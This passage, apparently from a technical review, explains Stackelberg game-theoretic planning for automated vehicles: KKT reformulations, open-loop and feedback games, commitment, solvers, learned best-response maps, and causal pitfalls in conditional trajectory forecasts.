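If the follower's problem is convex and its constraints meet a constraint qualification, every response that satisfies the KKT conditions is a best response. Salas proves that the single-level problem then has the same optimal plans as the nested one. *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* (Ghosh and Reddy, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for multi-step games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear constraints that can depend on both players. This result requires the follower's cost to be strictly convex, which makes the best response unique. The complementarity conditions still generally make the single-level problem non-convex, so a local solver can miss the leader's best plan.

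It can also stop at a plan that isn't a local optimum of the nested problem. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) traces this to follower problems with more than one valid set of multipliers. In an exercise by Salas, the leader minimises $(u-1)^2 + (v-1)^2$ while the follower makes $v$ as large as $v \le 1-u$ and $v \le 1+u$ allow. At $u = 0$ both limits are active, and any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 1 satisfy the conditions. If the solver sets the first limit's multiplier to 0 and the second's to 1, complementarity keeps $v = 1 + u$ for small changes, so $u$ can only stay at 0 or fall. The leader's objective rises as $u$ falls, so the solver stops at an objective value of 1, although raising $u$ to 0.5 would halve it.

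A true best response can also fail the conditions if the follower's constraints don't satisfy a constraint qualification. In another of Salas's examples, the leader's best plan leaves the follower exactly one option. That option is automatically the best response, but no multipliers satisfy the conditions there, so the single-level problem excludes the plan. A merge that left the other driver only one collision-free path could be excluded for the same reason.

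A bigger difficulty on the road is that the follower's problem isn't convex. Take the driver from the earlier example, who must end up at least 10 metres ahead of the merging car or 10 metres behind it, with a cost of $(y-2)^2$, where $y$ is the distance ahead. Writing the limit as $100 - y^2 \le 0$ gives the multiplier $\mu = (y-2)/y$. The multiplier is 0.8 for going in front and 1.2 for dropping behind, so both responses satisfy every optimality condition. The solver chooses $v$ as well as $u$, so it can take whichever response is better for the leader. If that is dropping behind, the planner predicts it even though going in front has a lower cost for the driver. A more thorough search doesn't help, because it is more likely to find the response that favours the leader.

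Burger and colleagues make the follower's problem convex by replacing its limits with linear approximations and its cost with a quadratic one. These approximations hold only near the planner's starting trajectory. If that trajectory puts the driver 12 metres behind, the linear version of $100 - y^2 \le 0$ is $y \le -10.17$. This requires slightly more distance than necessary and rules out going in front, so the KKT conditions give the best response of a driver who has already decided to drop behind. To allow for both manoeuvres, a planner would have to solve the problem from a starting trajectory for each and compare the driver's two costs.

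### Influence and courtesy in simulation

Burger and colleagues' method allows limits that Sadigh's could only represent as penalties. Besides the limit on braking, each car's forward acceleration can't exceed 3 metres per second squared, or its sideways acceleration 4 metres per second squared. Two circles cover each car, and circles belonging to different cars may not overlap. Complementarity has to hold for each of the follower's limits at each of the 30 steps. Burger and colleagues relax this requirement with a single bound on the sum of all the products $\mu_j g_j$.

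All their simulations start from the lane change described earlier, with both cars travelling at 10 metres per second. In the first experiment, the leader's cost penalises any difference between the follower's speed and 7.5 metres per second. The leader moves in front and brakes, and the follower has to slow down. In the second, the cost penalises the follower's distance from the next lane to the left. The leader brakes hard and steers left, which makes the follower move into that lane.

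In the other experiments, the leader has an ordinary driving goal. Setting the cooperation weight $\alpha$ to zero produced the aggressive lane change, and setting it to 0.99 produced the excessive caution. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the leader accelerates above its preferred speed so that the follower brakes less.

Burger and colleagues also tried a courtesy constraint, which allows the leader only plans that make the follower brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. The follower brakes harshly without the constraint, but when it is imposed, the leader speeds up during the lane change and the follower's braking stays within the limit. The constraint restricts the leader's plan, and the follower remains able to brake harder. This differs from a limit on what the follower can do. In the quadratic merge, if the driver can't yield more than 0.5, the leader pushes at 1.25. If the driver could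 yield more but the leader's plan may not require it, the leader must stop at a push of 1, and its cost rises from 1.125 to 1.25.

The simulations involve two cars, and Burger and colleagues assume that the planner has a fairly good estimate of the follower's cost. The cap applies to the braking the planner predicts. Suppose a plan requires the driver to slow by 5 metres per second within 2.5 seconds, which means braking at exactly 2 metres per second squared. A driver who notices the lane change a second late would have to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to reach the same speed in time.

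### An overtaking controller

*A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* simplifies the problem enough to use KKT conditions in real time. An automated car passes a human-driven car and returns to its lane. One controller steers, a second sets the acceleration, and each takes the other's latest plan as given. With small steering angles, this split makes the equations of motion linear. Every 0.1 seconds, the steering controller plans two seconds ahead in 20 steps.

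The human driver's cost is quadratic and represents a driver who wants to hold a steady speed, avoid hard braking or acceleration, and open up a gap once the automated car is slightly in front. The researchers fit the weights by trial and error to highD, a set of recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways.

The driver's original problem includes a collision limit that depends on the automated car's sideways position. But in the single-level version, the driver has multipliers only for the speed and acceleration limits, and the collision limit constrains only the automated car. Steering appears nowhere else in the driver's problem, so changing the steering plan cannot alter the predicted response within a single computation. The steering controller therefore plans around a forecast, based on the driver's cost, that changes only between computations as the cars move.

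The acceleration controller allows for errors in that prediction. It treats the driver's acceleration as normally distributed around the predicted value, with a variance estimated from the highD dataset. The variance is largest when the overtaking car is half a second ahead. The controller requires the collision limit to hold with at least a chosen probability.

The tests used three simulated drivers: one who yields, one who speeds up and one who doesn't react. The first two choose their speed with the same kind of cost function as in the controller, but with different weights. The results for the driver who speeds up were:

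| Controller | Sideways acceleration when returning to the lane (m/s²) | Time in the overtaking lane (s) | Smallest time gap after returning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.179 | 21.4 | 1.19 |
| Earlier version, steering only | did not complete the return | 48.1 | – |
| Mixed-integer | 0.748 | 29.2 | 1.65 |
| Nonlinear, risk-aware | 0.632 | 17.5 | 0.50 |

Averaged over all three drivers, the game-theoretic controller's root-mean-square sideways acceleration was 75 percent lower than the mixed-integer controller's and 72 percent lower than the nonlinear controller's. The nonlinear controller spent less time in the overtaking lane than the game-theoretic one did, but its gap of 0.50 seconds is below the 0.8 seconds that the paper treats as critical. The mixed-integer controller left a larger gap in front of the driver who sped up than the game-theoretic one did.

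The game-theoretic controller averaged 0.058 seconds per computation, within its 0.1-second cycle, while the nonlinear one took 1.49 seconds. None of the tests compared the game-theoretic controller with a version that used a simpler forecast of the driver, so they don't show how much of its performance comes from the game.

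## Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

Sadigh's planner, like Burger and colleagues', optimises a whole trajectory and assumes that the human driver responds to all of it, although a real driver sees only what the car has done so far. A planner can allow for this by treating the merge as a series of moves in which both drivers watch the road and can change course. The solution may then be very different, because the car can back down.

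### What the follower sees

*On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973) extended von Stackelberg's game to problems of control over time. In the open-loop version, the leader chooses its entire sequence of actions at the start. The follower sees the whole sequence, then chooses its own. Neither player changes its plan afterwards, whatever happens on the road.

Their second paper that year, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, let the players' actions depend on the state and introduced the feedback version. At each step, both players see the current state. The leader chooses its action for that step only, and the follower sees this action before responding. The solution is a pair of feedback policies, $a = \pi_L(s)$ for the leader and $b = \pi_F(s,a)$ for the follower, where $s$ is the state and $a$ and $b$ are their actions.

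With half-second steps, the follower only needs to recognise what the car does in the next half-second. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution*, consider the feedback version more reasonable than the open-loop version in many economic settings too. A firm that must move first in each period may not be able to announce everything it will do later.

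### A car that can stop

Suppose the human driver first brakes or holds speed, and the automated car then goes or stops. Each cell gives the car's cost, then the human's.

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Human brakes | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Human holds speed | 10, 10 | 3, 0 |

In the open-loop version, the car commits to an action before the human chooses. If it commits to going, the human brakes, because braking has a cost of 2 and holding speed has a cost of 10. If it commits to stopping, the human holds speed and the car's cost is 3. The car therefore commits to going, with a cost of 0 for the car and 2 for the human.

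In the feedback version, the car decides after seeing what the human did. If the human braked, the car's best action is to go. If the human held speed, going would cost the car 10 and stopping would cost it 3, so it stops. The human can work this out in advance. Braking would cost the human 2 and holding speed nothing, so the human holds speed. The car then stops at a cost of 3, whereas its cost would have been 0 if it could not react.

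The car would keep its advantage if it could react but had committed in advance to a rule for doing so. Cruz describes a closed-loop version of the game, in which the leader announces such a rule at the start and keeps to it. The car could announce that it will go whatever the human does, and the human would brake, but this amounts to a threat that the car would prefer not to carry out.

In some games the best threats are extreme. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, give an example with linear motion and quadratic costs in which the leader does best by reacting to the state as steeply as a preset bound allows. With a steep rule, the leader punishes any departure from its preferred path, and the rule adds nothing to the leader's own cost as long as the follower stays on that path.

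On the road, a threat like this is a gamble. If a collision has a cost of 10 and the human brakes with probability $p$, the committed car's expected cost is $10(1-p)$, so committing is better than a guaranteed cost of 3 only if $p$ is above 0.7. If the collision cost were 1,000, $p$ would have to be above 0.997.

### Why replanning undermines commitment

As the quadratic merge showed, a planner can ease off each time it replans. In the two-step example, a planner that computes an open-loop plan at every step first plans to go and predicts that the human will brake. If the human holds speed, the planner replans, finds that stopping is now better, and stops. A human who has met cars that plan this way will therefore hold speed. Even with an exact model of the human's objective, the planner can still make the wrong prediction, because the human responds to what the car will actually do.

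Cruz makes the general point that the follower has no reason to change strategy partway through as long as the leader keeps to its own. The leader usually does have a reason to change. If it is allowed to recompute its plan, it may carry out only the first part of each plan, and its actions may fluctuate.

Lü and colleagues call a solution time-consistent if restarting the game partway along its path gives the same plan for the remaining time. They prove that the open-loop solution is not time-consistent, even in a one-dimensional game without random disturbances. The leader's optimality conditions contain a variable $y$, which represents how the leader's later actions influence the follower's earlier ones. At the start there are no earlier actions to influence, so $y = 0$, and every restart resets it to zero. A time-consistent plan would therefore need $y = 0$ throughout. The equations would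 then make the leader's action and the state zero throughout as well, which is impossible if the initial state is nonzero.

The replanned open-loop solution can differ from the feedback solution even if nothing unexpected happens. In an example from Li and colleagues, the leader moves towards the origin first in the feedback solution, and the follower then goes after it. If the leader instead recomputes an open-loop plan at each step, it stays where it is and waits for the follower to approach.

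A feedback leader can also do worse than at a Nash equilibrium, which is impossible for a leader who makes a single decision and faces a unique best response. Başar and colleagues credit Simaan and Cruz with the first example. Adding a step to the quadratic merge gives another. Suppose the main-lane driver can first close the gap, at a cost of 1 to that driver, and that this keeps the merging car on the ramp, at a cost of 4 to the merging car. If the two would then play the Nash pair, the main-lane driver expects a cost of 0.89 and leaves the gap open. If the merging car would lead, the main-lane driver expects a cost of 1.28 and closes the gap, so the merging car's cost is 4 instead of the 0.89 it would have had under the Nash pair.

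### Working backwards with an imperfect follower

Dynamic programming solves the feedback game from the last step to the first. Let $V_L^k(s)$ and $V_F^k(s)$ be the costs that the leader and the follower can expect from step $k$ onwards in state $s$. Both are zero after the last step. For each pair of actions $a$ and $b$, the equations of motion give the next state $s'$, and the follower's expected cost is

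$$Q_F^k(s,a,b) = c_F(s,a,b) + V_F^{k+1}(s'),$$

where $c_F$ is the follower's cost for the current step. A perfectly rational follower would choose the $b$ with the lowest $Q_F^k$. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a noisily rational follower instead, with the quantal response model:

$$P^k(b \mid s,a) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_F^k(s,a,b)}}{\sum_{\tilde b} e^{-\beta Q_F^k(s,a,\tilde b)}}.$$

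As before, $\beta$ sets how consistent the driver is. The leader averages over the possible responses,

$$Q_L^k(s,a) = \sum_b P^k(b \mid s,a)\,\big[c_L(s,a,b) + V_L^{k+1}(s')\big],$$

and chooses the action $a^*$ with the lowest average cost. The values for this step are then

$$V_L^k(s) = Q_L^k(s,a^*), \qquad V_F^k(s) = \sum_b P^k(b \mid s,a^*)\,Q_F^k(s,a^*,b),$$

and the algorithm moves back one step. (Fisac and colleagues use rewards, which reverses the signs.) Because $V_F^{k+1}$ already includes the car's later reactions, this follower takes into account how the car will respond. Sadigh's follower does not.

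The value of commitment depends on $\beta$. In the two-step example with $\beta = 1$, the human brakes 12 percent of the time when facing a car that can react, and that car's expected cost is 2.64. A car committed to going has an expected cost of almost zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the human is unpredictable enough that it is better to keep the option of stopping. The expected cost is 1.65 for the car that can react and 3.10 for the car committed to going, which is worse than committing to stopping.

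### A coarse game that guides a detailed planner

The full state of two cars has too many variables for this recursion. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve a simplified game with a five-second horizon and use its values to guide a detailed planner whose horizon is only half a second.

The simplified game has ten steps of 0.5 seconds on a straight two-lane highway, with the human driving at about 30 metres per second. Each driver can change sideways speed instantly, up to a limit that allows a lane change in about 1.5 seconds. In one version, the human always stays in the left lane, and the state consists of the distance between the cars along the road, the automated car's sideways position and the difference in speed. The grid is 101×17×43, or about 74,000 states. A second version adds the human's sideways position on a coarser grid of 75×12×12×21, or about 227,000 states.

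Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance and stored them in a table. The detailed planner uses a more realistic vehicle model with five steps of 0.1 seconds. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{5} c_L(x_t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + V_L\big(g(x_5)\big),$$

where $g$ converts the detailed state into a state of the simplified game. The car never carries out the actions from the simplified game. That game only supplies an estimate of what each position will be worth over the following five seconds. Within the half-second, the planner uses iterated best response and leaves out the influence term.

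In the tests, a simple trajectory optimiser simulated every human driver and correctly predicted the automated car's path for the next half-second. Both cars' objectives favoured the left lane, and the automated car's also favoured being in front and keeping to a target speed of about 35 metres per second. Fisac and colleagues compared the detailed planner alone with the same planner guided by each grid.

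| Manoeuvre | Detailed planner alone | With the smaller grid | With the larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge, starting ahead in the right lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly | Merged quickly |
| Hard merge, starting behind in the right lane | Passed but did not merge | Passed and merged | Passed and merged |
| Overtaking, starting behind in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Changed lanes, passed and returned | Pressed the human to move over, and changed lanes itself if that failed |

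With the larger grid, the car drives up close behind the human driver because, in the simplified game, this gives the human a reason to change lanes. Few people would want a car that tailgates, but Fisac and colleagues point out that the behaviour depends on the objective, which can include the comfort and safety of other drivers.

Fisac and colleagues tested whether the detailed planner had failed only because it didn't look far enough ahead. They gave it a two-second horizon and started its search from several trajectories, with the wheels turned fully left, fully right or straight. The planner could no longer run in real time, and longer horizons were intractable. In the overtaking test, the car still stayed behind the human, with or without the influence term, even though the simulated human knew the car's plan. When the human held a steady 24 metres per second, the car had to brake abruptly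 because the planner predicted at every step that the human would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

Fisac and colleagues conclude that the open-loop assumption was the cause, and the test with the slow driver supports this, because the planner kept predicting a response to its plan that never came. The overtaking test is weaker evidence because the horizons were still unequal. At its target speed, the car gains about 5 metres per second on the human, so going from 10 metres behind to 10 metres ahead takes about four seconds. A two-second plan may end before the benefits of overtaking appear.

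Adding the influence term to the guided planner made it more aggressive. With either grid, the car in the hard merge tried to enter the left lane before it had passed the human, and the two collided. The version with the smaller grid was similarly aggressive in the overtaking test. The term made no difference in other situations and takes much more computation, so Fisac and colleagues left it out.

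They attribute the collision to overconfidence that the human would make way in advance. But the simulated human knew the car's path for the next half-second, so this can't be the whole explanation. The planner also assumed that the human was planning five seconds ahead, while the simulated human was a simple short-term optimiser. That mismatch may have contributed, and the influence term would have made the car rely more heavily on the wrong assumption.

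Confidence in the model also affected whether the car overtook. In the simplified game, the car passed the human when $\beta = 1$ but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver was more likely to do something that risked a collision.

### Trucks and a human at the keyboard

Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues tested the same approach in *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, with a human driver steering a simulated car from a keyboard. The car was overtaking a line of four automated trucks when a countdown warned of an oncoming vehicle, so the driver had to cut in between two of them. The truck just behind the gap, which planned with a simplified game, braked early and opened a wide gap. A version that looked only half a second ahead didn't brake until the car was already merging, and in a more difficult run it almost hit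 the car.

When the countdown was only for an off-ramp and the driver didn't need to merge, the truck that planned with the game closed the gap slightly to discourage the car from cutting in. The truck's objective included a heavy penalty for a collision between the car and the oncoming vehicle. Stefansson and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the truck might close the gap to block the car even in an emergency.

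These were a few case studies, and in each comparison the human could react to only one of the controllers. Stefansson and colleagues recorded the human's driving with the game-based controller and replayed it for the short-sighted one. They report similar behaviour when they recorded with the short-sighted controller and replayed the driving for the game-based one.

### Feedback policies near one trajectory

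Li and colleagues avoid a grid by computing feedback policies only around a single trajectory. Their solver starts with a guess at both cars' paths. Around this guess, it makes linear approximations of the equations of motion and the limits, and a quadratic approximation of each player's Lagrangian, which combines the cost with the constraints and their multipliers. The result is a linear-quadratic game.

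The solver works backwards through this game. At the last step, the follower's KKT conditions show how its best action changes with the state and the leader's action. This linear rule becomes a constraint in the leader's problem, which gives the leader's rule for the same step. Both rules then become constraints in the problems for the previous step. Once the solver reaches the first step, it has a direction in which to change the whole trajectory. It moves the trajectory in that direction, by a smaller amount if the full change doesn't reduce the error in the KKT conditions enough, and builds a new approximation around the result.

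Limits on the players' actions make their policies hard to differentiate. In a one-step example from the paper, a player wants its action $u$ to match the state $x$, with cost $(u-x)^2$, but $u$ cannot be negative. The best policy is $u = x$ when $x$ is positive and $u = 0$ otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. The interior-point method replaces the complementarity condition $\gamma u = 0$, where $\gamma$ is the multiplier, with $\gamma u = \rho$ for a small positive $\rho$. Combining this with the stationarity condition $2(u-x) = \gamma$ gives a smooth policy,

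$$u = \frac{x + \sqrt{x^2 + 2\rho}}{2}.$$

For instance, at $x = 0$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the action is 0.1 instead of 0. As the solver reduces $\rho$ in stages, the policy approaches the true one.

The "approximate" in the paper's title refers to a further shortcut. The leader's conditions contain the slope of the follower's policy, so a Newton step for the leader needs the slope's own rate of change. With more players or time steps, the solver would need ever higher derivatives. Li and colleagues drop all of them except the first and call the resulting linear rule a quasi-policy. In the one-step example, this matters little away from the kink. At $x = 1$, cutting $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.0002 reduces the neglected second derivative from 0.019 to 0.0002. At the kink, the same cut raises it from 2.5 to 25. The shortcut is therefore least reliable when a driver is just reaching a limit, such as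 maximum braking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle lead to a different policy from the true one.

The equilibrium is also only local, so one of the players might do better with a very different action. The computed policies are reliable only near the trajectory. If the cars deviate from it, the policies still give a response, but it is only approximately optimal.

Li and colleagues tested the solver on two lanes merging into one, with 20 time steps, nonlinear vehicle motion, a minimum distance between the cars, and limits on steering and acceleration. The leader's goal was to reach a set lateral position and match the follower's speed. The solver converged from all ten starting states tested, which were close to one another. In the case shown with a first guess that took the leader across the road boundary, the solver brought the path back within the limits by the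 sixth iteration.

The follower's objective in this test penalised only turning away from straight ahead and using the controls. The follower had no preferred speed and gained nothing from being in front, so it was an unusually accommodating driver. The test shows that the solver can handle realistic constraints, but a follower who wanted to keep its place would have made the merge harder.

### Newer solvers

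Some later work gives exact results for simpler games. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* finds feedback policies for linear-quadratic games by solving one large complementarity problem covering every step. The inequality constraints apply to the state and to extra decisions that don't affect how the state changes, so a simple cap on acceleration doesn't fit directly. Ghosh and Reddy's exact method is for the open-loop game.

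Lü and colleagues look for a linear rule that the leader has no reason to abandon later. They allow random disturbances and require the follower's response to be optimal for every such rule the leader might use. In their linear-quadratic setting, the leader's and follower's rules also form a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that several cases, including games with a single state variable and one control per player, have a unique solution over any finite horizon. These results don't cover hard limits or the nonlinear motion of real cars.

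Khan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations*, build on Li and colleagues' shortcut. Their solver handles groups in which some vehicles lead others while the rest choose simultaneously. In one simulation, planned over ten half-second steps, a fourth vehicle merges into a convoy of three. If the convoy's front vehicle leads the merging one in the game, the front vehicle speeds up and stays ahead. If the two choose simultaneously, the front vehicle holds back and the merging vehicle goes first.

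The solver is fast enough for real robots. In a game where one small ground vehicle guarded another against a pursuing third, it computed a plan covering one second in an average of 13.6 milliseconds, and the robots replanned throughout. The solver accepts only equality constraints, so the convoy simulation discourages collisions with a penalty in the objective rather than forbidding them. The players also choose whole trajectories instead of feedback policies, so a leader plans as if it will keep to its trajectory, even though it can change it the next time it replans.

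## Learning the response from data

Most of the planners described so far compute the follower's response from a cost function while the car is driving. The response can also be learned in advance. Given enough examples of a leader's plan $u$ and the follower's answer $v$, a neural network can be trained to compute a map $B(u)$ that approximates the best response $v^*(u)$. The planner then runs the network instead of solving the follower's optimization problem. It no longer needs the follower's cost function, but the response it uses depends on where the examples came from.

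### A best-response map in a racing game

Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, built a best-response map for a simulated race between two model-sized cars on a quarter-circle track. The cars have a wheelbase of 26 centimetres and a top speed of 2 metres per second. Player 1 is the planner's own car and Player 2 is its rival. Their trajectories, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each cover ten steps of 0.05 seconds.

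The training set has 27,067 sample trajectories. The network receives Player 2's current state and the states that Player 1 plans to pass through, and returns Player 2's steering and acceleration for all ten steps. The equations of motion turn the steering and acceleration into a path, so every predicted path is one that Player 2's car can follow. Training penalises errors in steering and acceleration, errors in the resulting path, and predicted paths that come within 25 centimetres of Player 1. On validation data, the predicted positions had a root-mean-square error of about 2.5 centimetres.

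Instead of solving both players' KKT conditions together, Rabbani and colleagues remove Player 2's conditions and put one constraint in their place:

$$Z_2 - B_2(Z_1) = 0.$$

The solver looks for trajectories that satisfy both this constraint and Player 1's KKT conditions. The problem no longer includes Player 2's objective, Player 2's multipliers, or the complementarity conditions on Player 2's limits.

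Player 1's conditions treat $Z_2$ as fixed, so the solution approximates a Nash equilibrium rather than a Stackelberg one. In the quadratic merge, this method would give the Nash push of 4/3 instead of the leader's 1.6.

A leader could use the same map, but would also need its slope to be accurate. Suppose the network had learned $v = u/2 + 0.01\sin(100u)$. Its predictions would never be off by more than 0.01, but its slope would vary between −0.5 and 1.5. A planner following the total derivative from the Nash push would get stuck in a false minimum close to where it started. The same error would move the Nash solution by less than 0.01.

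Rabbani and colleagues tested the method from 1,200 starting positions with the cars at most 0.7 metres apart. They compared it with iterated best response and with DGSQP, a solver that handles both players' optimality conditions at once. Both had full access to Player 2's objective and limits.

| Method | Knows the rival's objective | Runs solved | Median time (s) | 95th-percentile time (s) | Solutions that broke the 25 cm limit |
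|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGSQP | Yes | 62.0% | 0.697 | 7.337 | 0.81% |
| Iterated best response | Yes | 88.4% | 0.243 | 0.838 | 8.39% |
| Learned map | No | 70.0% | 0.838 | 2.204 | 7.14% |

The learned map reduced the information needed here but did not save time. Iterated best response was more than three times as fast, even though it solved the rival's problem repeatedly. The map's median time of 0.838 seconds was also longer than the half-second that the plan covers, although Rabbani and colleagues had not yet optimised their code. In runs that both methods being compared had solved, Player 1's cost was about the same with the map as with either alternative, so the missing information did little harm in those cases.

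Of the 360 failures, 358 occurred because the solver found no trajectory that satisfied all the constraints. Rabbani and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and a check for plans unlike those in the training set. They computed single plans and did not run races in which the cars replanned.

### Scoring plans with conditional forecasts

On public roads, the examples have to come from recorded traffic. The network in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* learned from 19 million scenes, or 18 years of continuous driving. In each scene, the training program picks one car at random and, 95 percent of the time, gives the network the path this car went on to take. The network then predicts the paths of up to 20 other vehicles over the next 15 seconds. Giving it the chosen car's path reduced its average error by 10 percent.

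To use such a network, a planner generates a set of candidate plans and feeds each one in as if it were the recorded path. It scores each plan together with the resulting forecast and carries out the best one. This is the leader's problem with a finite list of plans and a learned response. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner of this kind performed better than the same planner with the car's own plan removed from the network's input.

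The on-ramp test by Mustafa and colleagues was less encouraging, because three simple planners using such forecasts overestimated how likely the other driver was to yield. The way these networks learn may be one cause.

### Forecasts and interventions

During training, the network sees a car's whole future path, including movements that the drivers around it had not yet seen and that were partly responses to what those drivers did. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) use a simulation in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* to show how this misleads a planner. Two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 metres per second and the automated car at 5. The automated car plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and go first.

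In the simulated traffic the forecast is based on, a car in this position speeds up only if it has the right of way, which usually means the other car has slowed down. The forecast conditioned on the plan therefore predicts that the human will yield every time and that there will be no collisions. Tang and colleagues then made the automated car carry out the plan whatever the human did. The human sometimes failed to yield, and started braking much later than forecast even when yielding.

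In the notation of causal inference, the two quantities are $P(v \mid u)$ and $P(v \mid do(u))$. The first is how often the response $v$ accompanied the plan $u$ in the recordings, and the second is how often $v$ would follow if someone imposed $u$ regardless of the circumstances. A planner needs the second because it imposes its plan.

Ordinary accuracy tests favour the wrong kind of model, one in which road users can react to movements that have not happened yet. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) predicts several road users together in half-second steps, so that each movement depends only on what has already happened. The paper also tests a version that receives one road user's entire future path from the start. The forecasts scored 0.395 with no information about that path, 0.410 when the network received it step by step, and 0.427 when it received the whole path at once (higher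 is better).

Seff and colleagues attribute much of the last gain to predictions that make no sense as reactions. Suppose an automated car has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind moves forward when the car in front does. A network whose input includes the automated car's upcoming move will predict that the car in front moves too, so a plan to drive into the space that car now occupies looks safe.

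As a remedy, Tang and colleagues tested blocking the inputs that carry future information backwards in time. They used Trajectron++, an existing forecasting network, and divided the automated car's next six seconds into three equal parts. They then used the Shapley value, which divides credit for a result among the inputs, to measure how much each part helped the network predict where others would be during the first two seconds. The car's actions after two seconds can't affect where others were before then, so the second and third parts should get no credit.

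Measured by final position error, the three parts received credit of 0.033, 0.012 and 0.011. These values fell to 0.016, 0.000 and 0.000 after Tang and colleagues blocked one faulty input. The repair hardly changed the distance errors, but the network's gain over an unconditional forecast fell from 13.4 to 4.8 percent on a measure of how much probability it had assigned to the true paths. A ranking based on that measure would put the faulty network first, so Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks exclude networks whose later inputs receive more than a small amount of credit. They also suggest forecasting all the cars jointly and then imposing the plan on the automated one, as Seff and colleagues' step-by-step version does.

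Both remedies put events in the right order, but a forecast can respect that order and still be wrong, as with the generous and stubborn drivers earlier, because human mergers read the other driver before they push in. Suppose half of all main-lane drivers always yield to a car that cuts in and half never do, and human mergers cut in on 90 percent of the drivers who yield and on 10 percent of those who don't. In 1,000 encounters they cut in 450 times on drivers who yield and 50 times on drivers who don't, so

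$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{cut in}) = \frac{450}{450 + 50} = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{cut in})) = \frac{500}{1000} = 0.5.$$

If an automated car cuts in on every driver, only half of them will yield. With the costs from the two-step example, where a collision cost 10 and stopping cost 3, the forecast puts the expected cost of going at 1. The actual expected cost is 5, which is more than the cost of stopping, so the car should have stopped.

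Blocking future information doesn't prevent this error, because the drivers' habits existed before anyone cut in. Testing the forecast on more recordings won't reveal it either, since the other driver also yields in 90 percent of the cut-ins in those recordings. Seff and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and don't claim that their network models causes. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* describes a related case, in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down for the same traffic light and the network can't distinguish this from one car reacting to the other.

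That paper suggests checking how likely a plan is before trusting the forecast for it, and Tang and colleagues want a detector for plans unlike the recorded ones. Such checks guard against unusual plans but would not flag the cut-in, because human drivers make it in half of all encounters.

A better remedy for this example is to give the network the same cues that the human mergers used. If its inputs show which kind of driver is coming, the correct forecasts of yielding are 100 percent for one kind and zero for the other, and the network will learn both from the recordings. Partial cues help less than one might expect. Suppose the car's sensors classify drivers correctly 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to what the human mergers notice. For a driver classified as willing to yield, a network trained on the recordings would forecast a 97 percent chance of yielding after a cut-in,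 but the true figure is 80 percent. For a driver classified as unwilling, it would forecast 69 percent, but the true figure is 20 percent.

Recordings of cut-ins would correctly show how drivers respond if the decision to cut in didn't depend on the other driver. Collecting such recordings on a road would mean cutting in on people who won't yield. A simulator can do this safely, but the recordings will be accurate only if its drivers respond as real ones do.

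### Stackelberg training in a simulator

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, moved the nested game from the road into training. The leader's decision is $\theta$, the weights of the neural network that drives the automated car. The followers' decision is $\phi$, the weights of the network that drives the vehicles around it. Each network has a loss, $L_L$ or $L_F$, that training tries to reduce. The automated car's network follows the total derivative

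$$\frac{dL_L}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_L}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial^2 L_F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_F}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial L_L}{\partial\phi}.$$

The derivative comes from the implicit formula in Sadigh's planner, with network weights in place of trajectories. The formula assumes that the other vehicles are already at a best response, but in practice their network takes one update at a time, so the derivative is approximate. After training, the car only has to run its network and doesn't solve a nested problem while driving.

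Niu and colleagues reward these followers when the automated car slows down or crashes, because they wanted to generate difficult test cases and train on them, not to imitate ordinary drivers. They took starting positions from the highD recordings and trained the automated car in ordinary simulated traffic before introducing the adversarial followers.

With five adversaries, and five updates of the car's network for each update of theirs, the car collided in 13.4 percent of runs, compared with 33.2 percent for the version from before the game against the same opponents. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the adversaries crashed into each other in 69 percent of the later version's runs, compared with 56 percent of the earlier version's, and such a crash ends the run before the automated car can collide.

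When the adversaries were the leaders, the trained car collided in 80.3 percent of runs in ordinary simulated traffic, compared with 15.7 percent for the car trained as leader. A car trained without any game did better than both, at 12.4 percent. Niu and colleagues describe their car as slightly inferior in this test and suggest that training against adversaries made it more conservative. The gap was wider with only one other vehicle on the road, where the car trained as leader collided in 10.3 percent of runs and the car trained without a game in 3.4 percent. All of these rates are far too high for a real car. Later work on training drivers in simulation has mostly dropped the leader.

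### Self-play

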